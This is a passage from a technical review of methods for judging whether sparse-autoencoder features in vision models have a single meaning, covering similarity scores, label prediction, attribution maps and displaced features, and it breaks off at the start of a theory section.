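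$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}, \qquad \mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a feature's activations on four photographs are 4, 4, 2 and 0, which rescale to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first two photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third. The pair of the first two has weight 1, each of their pairs with the third has weight 0.5, and every pair with the fourth has weight 0. The score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

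The preprint's formula instead divides by the number of ordered pairs, N(N − 1), rather than by the sum of the weights. The same feature would then score 2/12, or 0.17. Adding four more photographs on which it doesn't fire would lower this to 2/56, or 0.04, even though the feature hasn't changed. A feature that fired at full strength on 50 identical images out of 50,000 would score about one millionth. Yet both versions of the paper report the same best scores, several of which are 1.00, so the experiments must have used the published formula, and the preprint seems to have stated it wrongly. Other researchers have since used the preprint's formula.

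Comparing features with ordinary neurons under the published formula also needs care. With DINOv2 as the encoder, neurons in CLIP score 0.01, while the best feature scores up to 0.86 in an autoencoder with no more features than the layer has neurons. Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. A neuron in these layers can take positive or negative values on any image, so a typical image ends up near 0.5 instead of at zero. With 50,000 such images, the pairs among a neuron's top 16 account for less than a millionth of the total weight. Even if all 16 showed koalas, the score would still be about the average similarity of two random images. The neurons' scores fit this explanation, because within each layer they are within a few ten-thousandths of 0.0135. We can therefore infer from a score of 0.01 that a neuron is active on almost every image, but we can infer very little about its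 strongest images.

Two very different features can also have the same score. A polysemantic feature might fire equally on two unrelated groups of images, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and zero between them. About half of the pairs are within a group, so the average similarity, which is the score, is about 0.45. A monosemantic feature for dogs of every breed might also score 0.45 because the breeds look only moderately alike. A histogram of the pair similarities would distinguish the two features.

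### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of 71 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, workers saw two grids, each with the top 16 images for one feature or neuron, and were asked "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers used the majority answer.

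According to the preprint, the majority chose the grid with the higher score in 79.0 percent of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. In the published version, these figures are 82.8, 56.6 and 100.0 percent. The published figures are probably correct, since a table in the preprint's appendix also shows agreement ranging from 56 to 100 percent.

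The overall figure is too favourable for everyday use because it gives equal weight to every score difference between 0 and 0.9. Within one autoencoder, the scores have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2, so two features picked at random typically differ by about 0.2. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with the score 66 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score therefore separates very coherent features from incoherent ones well but is rather poor at ranking the features in between.

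The wording of the question also limits the conclusion. The workers judged whether images looked similar, which is what the score computes, so their answers support the score as a measure of coherence. Their answers can't show that a feature has a single meaning across its whole range, because the workers saw only its top 16 images.

### Sparser and wider autoencoders

Sparsity raised the average score. When Pach and colleagues allowed about 50 active features per image, the average was 0.07 and the autoencoder kept 74.9 percent of the variance in the model's activations. With one active feature per image, the average rose to 0.37, but the autoencoder kept only 31.3 percent. A high score can therefore come from leaving out whatever is hard to describe. Sharma's autoencoder kept 99.78 percent of the variance, so it is not surprising that its features look somewhat mixed.

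Width had a less simple effect. In one series of autoencoders, the best score rose from 0.82 with as many features as neurons to 1.00 with 64 times as many. The average rose from 0.16 to 0.23 at four times the width, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times. The worst score also fell, from 0.01 to −0.12. We would expect more extreme scores in both directions if features in a wide autoencoder fire on very few images, because the score of a feature that fires on only two images is the similarity of that single pair. Some of the perfect scores may come from near-duplicate photographs in the test set. Reporting the number of active images next to each score would show whether the extreme scores belong to features that fire on few images.

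### Steering LLaVA with single features

Pach and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature has the effect that its top images suggest. They used LLaVA, which passes patch vectors from CLIP to a language model that answers questions about the image. They placed an autoencoder between CLIP and the language model, set one feature to a chosen value at every patch, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model. In one test, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a feature whose top images showed pencils, the poem first took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually was only about pencils.

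The published version adds a larger test with 100 features, in which another language model judged the results. The comparison method, difference in means, steers a model along the difference between its average activations with and without a concept.

| Test | Outcome | Autoencoder feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a concept | Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| | Model still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
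| | Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressing a concept | Concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| | Unrelated content remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| | Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The features were about as effective as the older method and did much less damage to the rest of the answer. This suggests that, for many features, the top images are a fair guide to what they do later in the model. But the concept failed to appear in about half of the insertion tests. A label based on the images that activate a feature can also be too narrow to describe its effect. Pach and colleagues found that a feature for golden retrievers could bring up anything related to dogs, perhaps because the language model doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the vision model.

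Steering also uses activations that the feature may never have on a real image. To suppress knives and laptops, Pach and colleagues set features to negative values, although the autoencoder only produces zero or positive ones. Successful steering shows that a large enough change along a feature's direction can alter the output, but not that the model depends on the feature at its usual strength. It therefore doesn't contradict Sharma's finding that switching features off changed no predictions.

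### A score without a second encoder

A MonoSemanticity score depends on the encoder as well as the feature. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between two images was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 (an image-text model) and 0.52 with CLIP. CLIP is anisotropic, meaning that its vectors crowd around a common direction, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. The same features scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

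Rescaling the scores against a baseline removes much of the inflation. In one of Pach and colleagues' autoencoders, the features average 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with CLIP. The model's ordinary neurons, which serve as the baseline, average 0.01 and 0.48. With the baseline set to 0 and perfect similarity to 1, the features score 0.22 and 0.27. The encoder also made little difference to the ranking in the user study, where agreement ranged from 60 to 100 percent when CLIP supplied the similarities for the same pairs. So anisotropy is a serious problem for comparing scores between studies, but a smaller one for ranking features with a single encoder.

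Filus and Pokuciński avoid the encoder altogether. Their Tversky score, which takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, describes each image by the autoencoder features that are active on it. A feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average activation on the training data. If B_n and B_m are the sets of active features for two images, the similarity is

$$J(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

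A feature's score is the average of J over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active. Suppose a wheel feature is active on three photographs. The first two also activate features for an engine and a window row, along with tarmac in the first and sky in the second. The third also activates features for a strut and grass. The first two photographs share three of five features, so J is 0.6. The third shares one of six features, the wheel, with each of the others, so J is 0.17 for both pairs. The wheel feature scores (0.6 + 0.17 + 0.17)/3, or about 0.31.

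Filus and Pokuciński reason that a feature with one meaning will appear in consistent surroundings. In their example, a feature for bird wings should often occur with features for beaks and feathers. Scoring features this way works for objects with a typical setting, but a feature for the colour red would fire on cars, apples and dresses and get a low score despite its clear meaning.

The MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores agree well when the encoder isn't very anisotropic. Their correlation across features was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 autoencoders that Filus and Pokuciński trained on DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. When the scores disagree, the MonoSemanticity score is sometimes clearly wrong. For example, two features had MonoSemanticity scores of around 0.3. The top images for the first mixed islands with musical instruments, while those for the second mixed animals, textures,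 boats and food. The second feature had the higher MonoSemanticity score, but its Tversky score was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the first.

### Deleting features from a linear probe

Filus and Pokuciński then asked whether autoencoders with higher scores have features that matter more for recognising a class. For each autoencoder, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the feature activations for each of 100 classes. They set the features with the largest weights for a class to zero and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that class fell. The table shows the correlation between the autoencoders' average scores and this drop in accuracy, across 18 autoencoders for each vision model.

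| Vision model | Features deleted | Correlation with Tversky score | Correlation with MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Both scores predict the loss well when only a few features are missing. The table doesn't establish that either score is better, because with 18 autoencoders, a 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.50 to 0.91, which includes 0.72.

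The correlations also compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show that a high-scoring feature matters more than a low-scoring one in the same dictionary. Sparsity may explain much of the pattern. When fewer features are active per image, each must carry more of the information about a class, so deleting one harms the probe more. Greater sparsity also tended to raise the Tversky score. The probe takes the autoencoder's features as input, but the vision model never uses them, so a feature can be essential to the probe and still have almost no effect on the classifier that the autoencoder is supposed to explain.

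### Wheels and engines in the same photograph

Both scores compare whole images, so they are unsuitable for the problem in Sharma's study, where features mixed several parts of an aircraft. Suppose 50 photographs show Boeing 737s from the side, with an average similarity of 0.8. One feature fires on the wheels in all of them. Another fires on the wheels in 25 photographs and on the engine in the other 25. If the two features activate equally strongly in each photograph, their MonoSemanticity scores are both about 0.8, because the formula uses the similarity of the photographs and the strength of the activation but not where the feature fires. Their Tversky scores are equal for the same reason.

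The scores can even rank such features in the wrong order. A feature that fires precisely on wheels, on every kind of aircraft, would activate on photographs of both airliners at a gate and biplanes in a field. If these photographs have an average similarity of 0.3, the cleanly isolated wheel feature scores 0.3, while the feature that mixes wheels and engines on 737s scores 0.8. Feature 2545 in Sharma's study, whose 50 strongest patches all came from 737s, would probably score very high.

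Photographs that separate the parts, such as 737s in flight with the wheels retracted, can help distinguish a wheel feature from an engine feature. They are a better solution than comparing crops around the active patches. Small crops would help, since a wheel and an engine look different up close, but they may leave out what the feature responds to, which can lie outside the patch where it fires. A larger crop of a 737's wheels also contains the engine, so crops of the two parts would again look alike.

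### Testing a label on new patches

A label makes predictions about images that nobody used to choose it, and those predictions can be wrong. The autointerpretability score, which researchers first developed for language models, measures how well they come true. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by turning patches into text:

1. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA describes the texture, shapes and colours in each cell.
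2. A language model reads the descriptions for five of a feature's ten strongest images, together with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes a label.
3. The same model reads the label and the descriptions for ten other images, five strong and five random, and predicts the activation in all 160 cells.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

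For one feature of an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, the model proposed green vegetation, especially leaves, grass and plants, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. Average correlations were much lower, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43 across combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the cells. This lowered the average for one autoencoder from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the cells contain.

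The study that produced the labels about branches and birds compared the language model with 16 people. The participants named the two features, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted activations on new images. On the 14 images where a correlation could be computed, the participants' scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval is so wide that the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. Both features also had everyday names, so the study doesn't show how the method handles a mixture of parts.

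The participants' predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the model. Even when nearly everyone can name a feature, the name predicts its activations only moderately well.

This score works on parts of images, so it can in principle detect a feature that responds to both wheels and engines. If the label mentions only wheels, the predictions for engines will be too low. But a cell covers a sixteenth of the image and may contain both parts, which weakens the test. The test images also come from the top of the ranking or from a random draw, so they include the feature's weaker activations only by chance, and inspection already misses those.

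A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a high score requires every step to have worked reasonably well. The descriptions may omit the detail a feature responds to, such as a pattern of rivets, and then no label could predict its activations. The language model may also propose a bad label for a clean feature.

### Why the standard measures disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated this score and six other measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. If all seven reflected how interpretable the features are, they should correlate with one another. Only three pairs had correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction. These pairs were all among sparsity, the overlap between feature directions, and the distance of those directions from real activations, and two of the correlations had the opposite sign to the one expected. Neither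 the MonoSemanticity score nor the autointerpretability score correlated strongly with any other measure.

The result for the MonoSemanticity score is doubtful because Chiaburu and colleagues used the preprint's formula, which divides by all pairs and so lowers the score of any feature that fires rarely. Their three kinds of autoencoder had about 50, 20 and 0.8 percent of their features active. In all nine combinations of vision model and image collection, the densest autoencoder scored highest and the sparsest lowest, an order the formula tends to produce whatever the features mean. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute their low scores to training on patches instead of whole images, but the formula could account for much of the difference. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with the published formula before concluding that the two scores measure different things.

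The disagreement among the other measures is more believable and not very surprising. Reconstruction error and the overlap between directions measure mathematical properties of the autoencoder, so neither should replace a test on images.

### One concept or several

These tests all require us to tell one concept from two, but the number of concepts depends on the vocabulary we use to describe them. A feature that fires on the wheels, engine and lower fuselage of a Boeing 737 represents three concepts if we label it from a list of aircraft parts, but only one if the list includes "rear underside of a 737". English has a word for the cockpit but none for the area around an airliner's rear wheels, and a vision model's features need not match English words.

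Fixing the vocabulary in advance makes the question answerable. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that a corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. For each feature, they took the set C of ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group h that contains them all. With L(h) as the set of ImageNet classes in that group, the feature's ontological coverage is

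$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

ImageNet has two classes of whale, the orca and the grey whale. A feature that fires on both and on nothing else has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. In one late layer of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that each perfectly covered a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Across all layers, only 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, though that is far more than the 6 found among the same number of random directions.

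A fixed vocabulary also determines which classes count as related. If the whale feature also fired on one class of warship, the smallest WordNet group containing all three classes would be something like "physical object", which includes most of the 1,000 classes, so the coverage would fall to almost zero. Yet the feature might respond consistently to a large dark shape on the sea. It would then count as polysemantic only because WordNet has no group for such shapes.

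Similarity scores also implicitly favor specific features over general ones. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of species, using a design called Matryoshka that orders features from general to specific. The average MonoSemanticity score was 0.06 for the most general group of features and 0.24 for the most specific. A feature that fires on all birds scores lower than one that fires only on owls because birds look less alike than owls do, but it is just as monosemantic if "bird" is in the vocabulary.

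If labels can use any vocabulary, any feature can be called monosemantic. We could invent a word that means "wheels, boarding stairs or airline logos" and say that a feature which fires on all three has one meaning. The best answer to this objection is that a label still has to predict new activations. In the invented example below, a researcher tests two labels for the 737 feature on six new patches.

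| New patch | Actual activation | Predicted by "landing gear" | Predicted by "rear underside of a 737" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737, rear wheels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 737, engine | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 737, belly with wheels retracted | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Airbus A320, rear wheels | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Biplane, wheels | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions from "landing gear" correlate with the actual activations at −0.16, and those from "rear underside of a 737" at 0.96. The activations can therefore be used to choose between the labels, provided the researcher has the right test images. If the researcher replaces the A320 and biplane patches with the tail of a 737, the correlation for "landing gear" rises to 0.63, which would seem good compared with Chiaburu and colleagues' averages.

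Accurate prediction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a long list can predict activations as well as a short phrase. "Wheels, boarding stairs or airline logos" might correlate at 0.96 with another feature's activations, and most people would still say it names three things. So a label's length matters as well as its accuracy. If a short phrase predicts a feature's activations about as well as the full list of parts, we have a good case for treating the feature as having one meaning. If every short phrase does much worse than the list, the feature is polysemantic relative to the vocabulary used for the labels.

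For an aircraft classifier, the more accurate label for a feature may be less informative. The label "landing gear" explains how the classifier recognises a 737, even if that explanation turns out to be false. The more accurate label, "rear underside of a 737", includes the answer in the explanation and doesn't identify which details distinguish that area from the same area of an A320.

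## Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

The labels "landing gear" and "rear underside of a 737" both describe what we can see in the patches where a feature fires. When we use either one, we assume that those patches also contain what makes the feature fire. In the late layers of a vision model, the cause may be elsewhere in the photograph, so a label based on the patches where a feature fires most strongly can be wrong even when the feature has one clear meaning.

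### How evidence reaches a distant patch

In a convolutional network, information spreads further with every layer. The last stage of Sharma's classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, passes the 7 × 7 grid through three blocks, each with filters seven patches wide. A filter centred on the middle patch covers the entire grid, and two filters in succession connect opposite corners. Each vector's theoretical receptive field, the part of the image that could influence it, is therefore the whole photograph.

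Most of that area has little influence in practice. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) cites earlier work in which the influence was concentrated in a much smaller, roughly bell-shaped region. The blurring tests showed that this region is still larger than one patch for Sharma's features.

Self-attention can move information across the whole image in a single step. Suppose an attention layer adds a "there are wheels in this picture" signal to every patch, with a strength of 3 times the share of attention the patch gives to the wheels. The wheel patch attends mostly to the fuselage and gives itself a share of 0.1, so it receives 0.3. A patch of empty sky gives the wheels a share of 0.9 and receives 2.7. A feature that responds to this signal fires nine times as strongly in the sky as on the wheels, so someone who looked only at its top patches would probably call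 it a sky feature.

### Too wide, displaced or scattered

A feature's region can be too wide, covering an object and its surroundings. It can be displaced from its cause, as in the sky example, or scattered over several separate places. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, show wide regions in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The feature that best matches a hat also fires on the wearer's black suit, and the best match for a chair spreads into the area around it. (Some maps have holes instead, such as one that covers only part of a banana.)

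A common measure of isolation is intersection over union, the number of patches in both regions divided by the number in either. In the invented example below, an aircraft's wheels occupy four patches.

| Region | Patches where the feature fires | Overlap with the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Too wide | All 4 wheel patches and 8 patches around them | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Displaced | 4 patches of sky | 0/8 = 0 |
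| Scattered | 2 wheel patches and 4 separate patches elsewhere | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The score is nearly the same for the wide region and the scattered one. The displaced feature gets the worst possible score, even if only wheels can activate it. To tell these cases apart, we need a second map that shows which parts of the image make the feature fire.

### Tracing a feature back to the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, produce such a map with the methods that researchers normally use to explain a model's output. The difference is that they explain a feature's activation instead of a logit. They trained an autoencoder on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, using 500 million image patches per layer. Their method then has three steps:

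1. They choose a feature and an image, and take the feature's activation at the patch where it is highest.
2. They pass this number backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the layers of CLIP. At each step, a method called AttnLRP divides the amount that has arrived at a unit among the inputs that produced it, according to how much each contributed.
3. They record how much arrives at each patch of the original image.

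The result is the feature's *effective receptive field* in that image. If z_k is the activation of feature k in image I, and A is the amount attributed to patch p, it is

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

In the wheel example, the 2.7 in the sky patch would go back to the wheels, and the sky would get nothing.

In a later paper, the same three researchers, Kim and colleagues, score each patch in such a map by the length of its attribution vector. A length can't be negative, so a patch that lowers the activation can score as highly as one that raises it.

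To check the maps, Han and colleagues start with a blank image and insert patches from the original, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. They compare orderings by the area under the curve of activation against the number of patches inserted. For example, a feature might have an activation of 4 on a full image of four patches. If one ordering gives activations of 3, 4, 4 and 4 after each insertion, the average is 94 percent of the full value. If another gives 0, 1, 1 and 4, the average is 38 percent.

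AttnLRP's ordering recovered activations faster than ranking the patches by the feature's own activation, and it also beat three other attribution methods. It helped a little even for features that fire on the thing they represent. But both papers show the comparison with activation ranking only as curves, without a number for the size of the gain. The earlier paper describes a large advantage across the layers, while the later one says attribution "generally" does better.

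Attribution can also beat activation ranking fairly easily in this comparison. For a displaced feature, activation ranking inserts the sky first by design, so any method that finds the wheels will do better. Han and colleagues don't report controls like those of Kuturin and colleagues, such as a random ordering or a central blob. A few patches on a blank canvas are also unlike anything in CLIP's training data. The test supports attribution as a better guide than the activation map, but it doesn't establish how accurate individual attribution maps are.

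The 2025 paper calls the method Causal Feature Explanation. In 2026 its authors renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and said they don't claim "formal causal identification". The new name is more accurate because attribution estimates what each patch contributed without changing the image.

### Pills, armour and the number three

One feature that Han and colleagues traced is most active on a patch of floor in the background. Attribution links its activation to spilled pills far from that patch. The researchers call the feature "despair" and report that it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

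If that is right, the feature has two visible causes that together suggest one idea. Attribution alone can't confirm this, because it divides the activation between the pills and the face whether the feature needs both or responds to each separately. Measuring the feature's activation on four versions of the photograph would settle the question: one with both, one with only the pills, one with only the face and one with neither. Han and colleagues don't report these activations.

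Kim and colleagues describe a feature in layer 22 whose most strongly activating patches have no obvious pattern. Its effective receptive field covers three circular objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They label it "three". A feature for a number would cover scattered regions, and it would score poorly on visual similarity because a digit doesn't look like two dogs and a person. But three images are weak evidence for the label, and two of them contain round objects, so the feature may be responding to roundness. Another feature, in layer 20, fires in scenes with knights, and attribution narrows the cause to the metal of their armour.

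Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose strongest patches didn't match the effective receptive field. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the few that did appear there all fired on the class token, which has no location in the image. Their share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22.

This count covers one model, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling was subjective. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the 95 percent interval around 14 percent would be about 9 to 22 percent. They were instead the first 100 features, which are probably among the most general in the dictionary because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka autoencoders. They include the "three" feature (number 14) and the armour feature (number 69). If abstract features are more likely to fire away from their cause, 14 percent may be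 too high for the dictionary as a whole.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a more regular kind of displacement in DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features, about eight of which are active in each vector, and identified the features that matter most for ImageNet classification. For rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included a feature that fires across much of the image but not on the animal. They call these features "Elsewhere" concepts.

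An ordinary background feature could produce the same activation map. To distinguish the two, Fel and colleagues hid random parts of the image, using 8,000 masked copies for each explanation. The score for part i is the feature's average activation over the copies in which that part stays visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

Here x ⊙ m is the image x under a random mask m, and f is the feature's activation. Suppose the activation is 4 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and each part of the image is independently visible in half of the masked copies. The rabbit then scores 4. A patch of grass scores 2, because the rabbit is visible in half of the copies that show the grass. In the real maps the animal scored highest, so a feature can depend on the rabbit even though it never fires at the rabbit's location.

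Fel and colleagues offer a plausible reason for storing evidence this way. Their classifier uses the average of all patch vectors together with the class token, so evidence counts wherever it is, and evidence in the background remains when something covers the animal. Sharma's classifier also averages its patches and could store evidence this way, although the eight chosen features fire mostly on aircraft parts.

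They interpret the features as meaning that the object exists but isn't here. The masking test gives good support for "the object exists", but "isn't here" may partly come from the autoencoder. It keeps only about eight features active per patch, so a moderately strong "rabbit present" feature could be dropped on the rabbit itself, where features for ears and fur are stronger. Researchers could check this by looking at the activations before the autoencoder discards the weaker ones.

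An Elsewhere feature would probably fail the blurring test from the aircraft study even if the classifier relied on the feature, because blurring the grass where it fires would leave the rabbit intact.

Hundreds of other features in the same dictionary have no location in the image because they fire only on registers, extra vectors that some versions of DINOv2 have for information about the whole image. These features respond to properties such as motion blur and lighting. Three more features are active throughout the dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A feature for the left side of any picture has a simple meaning even though it doesn't isolate an object.

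Registers give the model somewhere other than ordinary patches to store such information. Without them, about 2 percent of DINOv2's patch vectors are unusually long. These vectors tend to be in empty background, and earlier researchers suspected they hold information about the whole image. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, propose that they store texture instead. They trained separate autoencoders on the long vectors and on registers in layer 8 of a small DINOv2, and had Gemma 3, a model that reads images and text, describe each feature's top nine patches. The descriptions for the long vectors mostly mentioned texture and background.

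This evidence is weak because it depends on the assumption that each vector describes its own patch. A captioner given a patch of blank wall will describe a wall, even if the vector stores information about a dog across the room. Varma and colleagues also report strong agreement between the activations and text in CLIP, but give no figure. Tracing the long vectors back to the image would test the two explanations more directly.

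Varma and colleagues' experiment on the features themselves doesn't settle the matter either. Setting the five most active register features to zero lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17 percent, compared with 0.31 percent for features of the long vectors. But setting the five least active register features to zero lowered it by 47.05 percent. As they recognise, the drop depends mainly on disturbing the registers enough, and very little on what the chosen features represent.

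### Comparing features with annotated objects

Larger studies need a way to measure where features fire without inspecting each one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that whole-image labels can't show whether a feature fires on the object it is named after or on the surroundings. The study therefore uses ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, two image datasets in which every pixel is labeled.

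Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use boxes around objects instead. They connect an image model to a language model and train the connection so that autoencoders already trained on text can also reconstruct the image's patch vectors, which means the features already have text labels. For 380 photographs, they took the three most active features in each layer and kept those whose labels matched an object in the picture. They checked whether the patch where each feature was most active was inside the object's box. The table gives the proportion of cases where it was, for three image models and three language models. I-JEPA is an image model that learns by predicting missing parts of an image's representation.

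| Image model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

With CLIP and the smallest language model, the "cat" feature usually fired most strongly on a patch outside the cat, even though the image contained a cat. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which matches whole images with captions and so does little to preserve where details are, whereas DINOv2 also learns from local crops. *CFM* (2026), a study of concepts in CLIP, similarly describes the model's patch vectors as noisy but retaining some spatial information.

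CLIP's score more than triples when only the language model and its connection to CLIP change, so the score doesn't depend on CLIP alone. The features belong to the language model, whose own attention layers can move the information again. Kravets and colleagues don't report what a random patch would score. If the average box covers a fifth of the picture, a random patch would score 0.2, about the same as CLIP with Gemma-2-2B.

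A feature that covers half of the picture can still pass the test behind DINOv2's high score, because the test uses only the strongest patch and a box contains background as well as the object. The score also doesn't contradict the existence of Elsewhere features. The test drops every feature whose label doesn't match an object, and a text label such as "cat" is unlikely to match a feature for "cat somewhere else", so the test probably leaves such features out.

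Han and colleagues' count of 14 percent is well below Kravets and colleagues' results for CLIP, where the top patch missed the box in 36 to 80 percent of cases, but the two studies used different features and methods. Han and colleagues studied features trained directly on CLIP and compared two maps by eye, while Kravets and colleagues tested only the most active features of a language model. Neither figure reliably estimates how many of CLIP's features are displaced.

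Liao and colleagues measured the whole region instead of its strongest patch. They compared the set of patches where a feature fires, M, with groups of patches C₁ to C_G that divide up the image, and kept the best match:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \max_{g} \frac{|M \cap C_g|}{|M \cup C_g|}$$

In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap between features and patch groups, averaged over the active features in 5,000 images, was 0.516 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.594 for one trained to respect the groups. The groups are called ground truth, but they come from the model's own attention patterns and the distances between patches, not from human annotation. The second autoencoder learned from groups made in the same way, so its higher overlap shows that the training worked and only indirectly that the features fit real objects better. The measure also picks the best group separately for each image, so a feature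 that covers exactly the hat in one photograph and exactly the dog in the next would get a perfect score.

Liao and colleagues measured coherence separately, with the MonoSemanticity score. In layer 15, the ordinary autoencoder's features that respond to both images and text scored 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text. They conclude that single-meaning features are harder to learn for images. That may be true, but we can't compare the two scores directly without knowing the average similarity of random image regions and of random pieces of text. Photographs of dogs can also differ in breed, pose and light, while the word "dog" is nearly the same input each time it appears.

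In their results, training on the groups improved isolation, since the regions fitted the groups better, but coherence if anything fell, since the images that activated the features became slightly less alike. In layer 15, the image score rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for features that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for features that respond only to images. The share of image-only features rose from 27 to 58 percent. Weighting the scores by these shares gives an overall average of 0.488 before training on the groups and 0.473 after.

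### One cause in the wrong place

A feature can also have one meaning without being cleanly isolated. A displaced feature can reasonably be treated as having one meaning if the same kind of evidence activates it in every image. To check this, we should compare the regions that drive the feature and ignore how varied the patches look where it fires. A feature with a scattered region can have one meaning for the same reason, as the feature for "three" does, but the scatter could equally come from several unrelated causes.

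Attribution also makes it easier to explain away a bad result. A researcher who finds no pattern in the strongest patches can look for one in the effective receptive fields, and with five images will often find one. A label based on effective receptive fields therefore needs the same test on new images as any other label.

A region that is too wide is the hardest to interpret, because each extra patch may be an independent cause or may only receive information from the object. Sharma's feature 2545, which fires on the rear wheels of a Boeing 737 and sometimes on the engine, is a good example. To find out which it is, a researcher could take photographs in which the feature fires on the engine, blur the wheels and the engine in turn, and record the activation at the engine patch each time. If the activation starts at 8, the possible results include these:

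| Activation with wheels blurred | Activation with engine blurred | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The wheels activate the feature, and its activation on the engine is displaced |
| 7 | 1 | The engine activates the feature by itself |
| 1 | 1 | The feature needs both, which fits "rear underside of a 737" |

With the first result, "landing gear" could be the right label even for patches that show an engine. The second result would be evidence against the feature having a single meaning if wheels also activate it in photographs with no visible engine.

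## Why features come out mixed or fragmented: theory and tests with known answers

A feature may fire on both wheels and engines because the classifier itself combines them, perhaps because together they identify a Boeing 737. In that case, the feature describes the classifier correctly. Alternatively, the classifier may keep them separate and the autoencoder may merge them. Looking at patches can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows which concepts a trained model stores. Researchers therefore choose their own concept directions, add them up to make artificial activation vectors, and train an autoencoder on those. If the features still come out mixed, the autoencoder caused the mixing.

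### When a mixed feature reconstructs better

The usual training loss covers reconstruction error and sparsity. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add polysemanticity as a third quantity, which researchers can calculate only when they know the true concept directions. For m features with directions u₁ to u_m, and concepts with directions v₁ to v_n, it is

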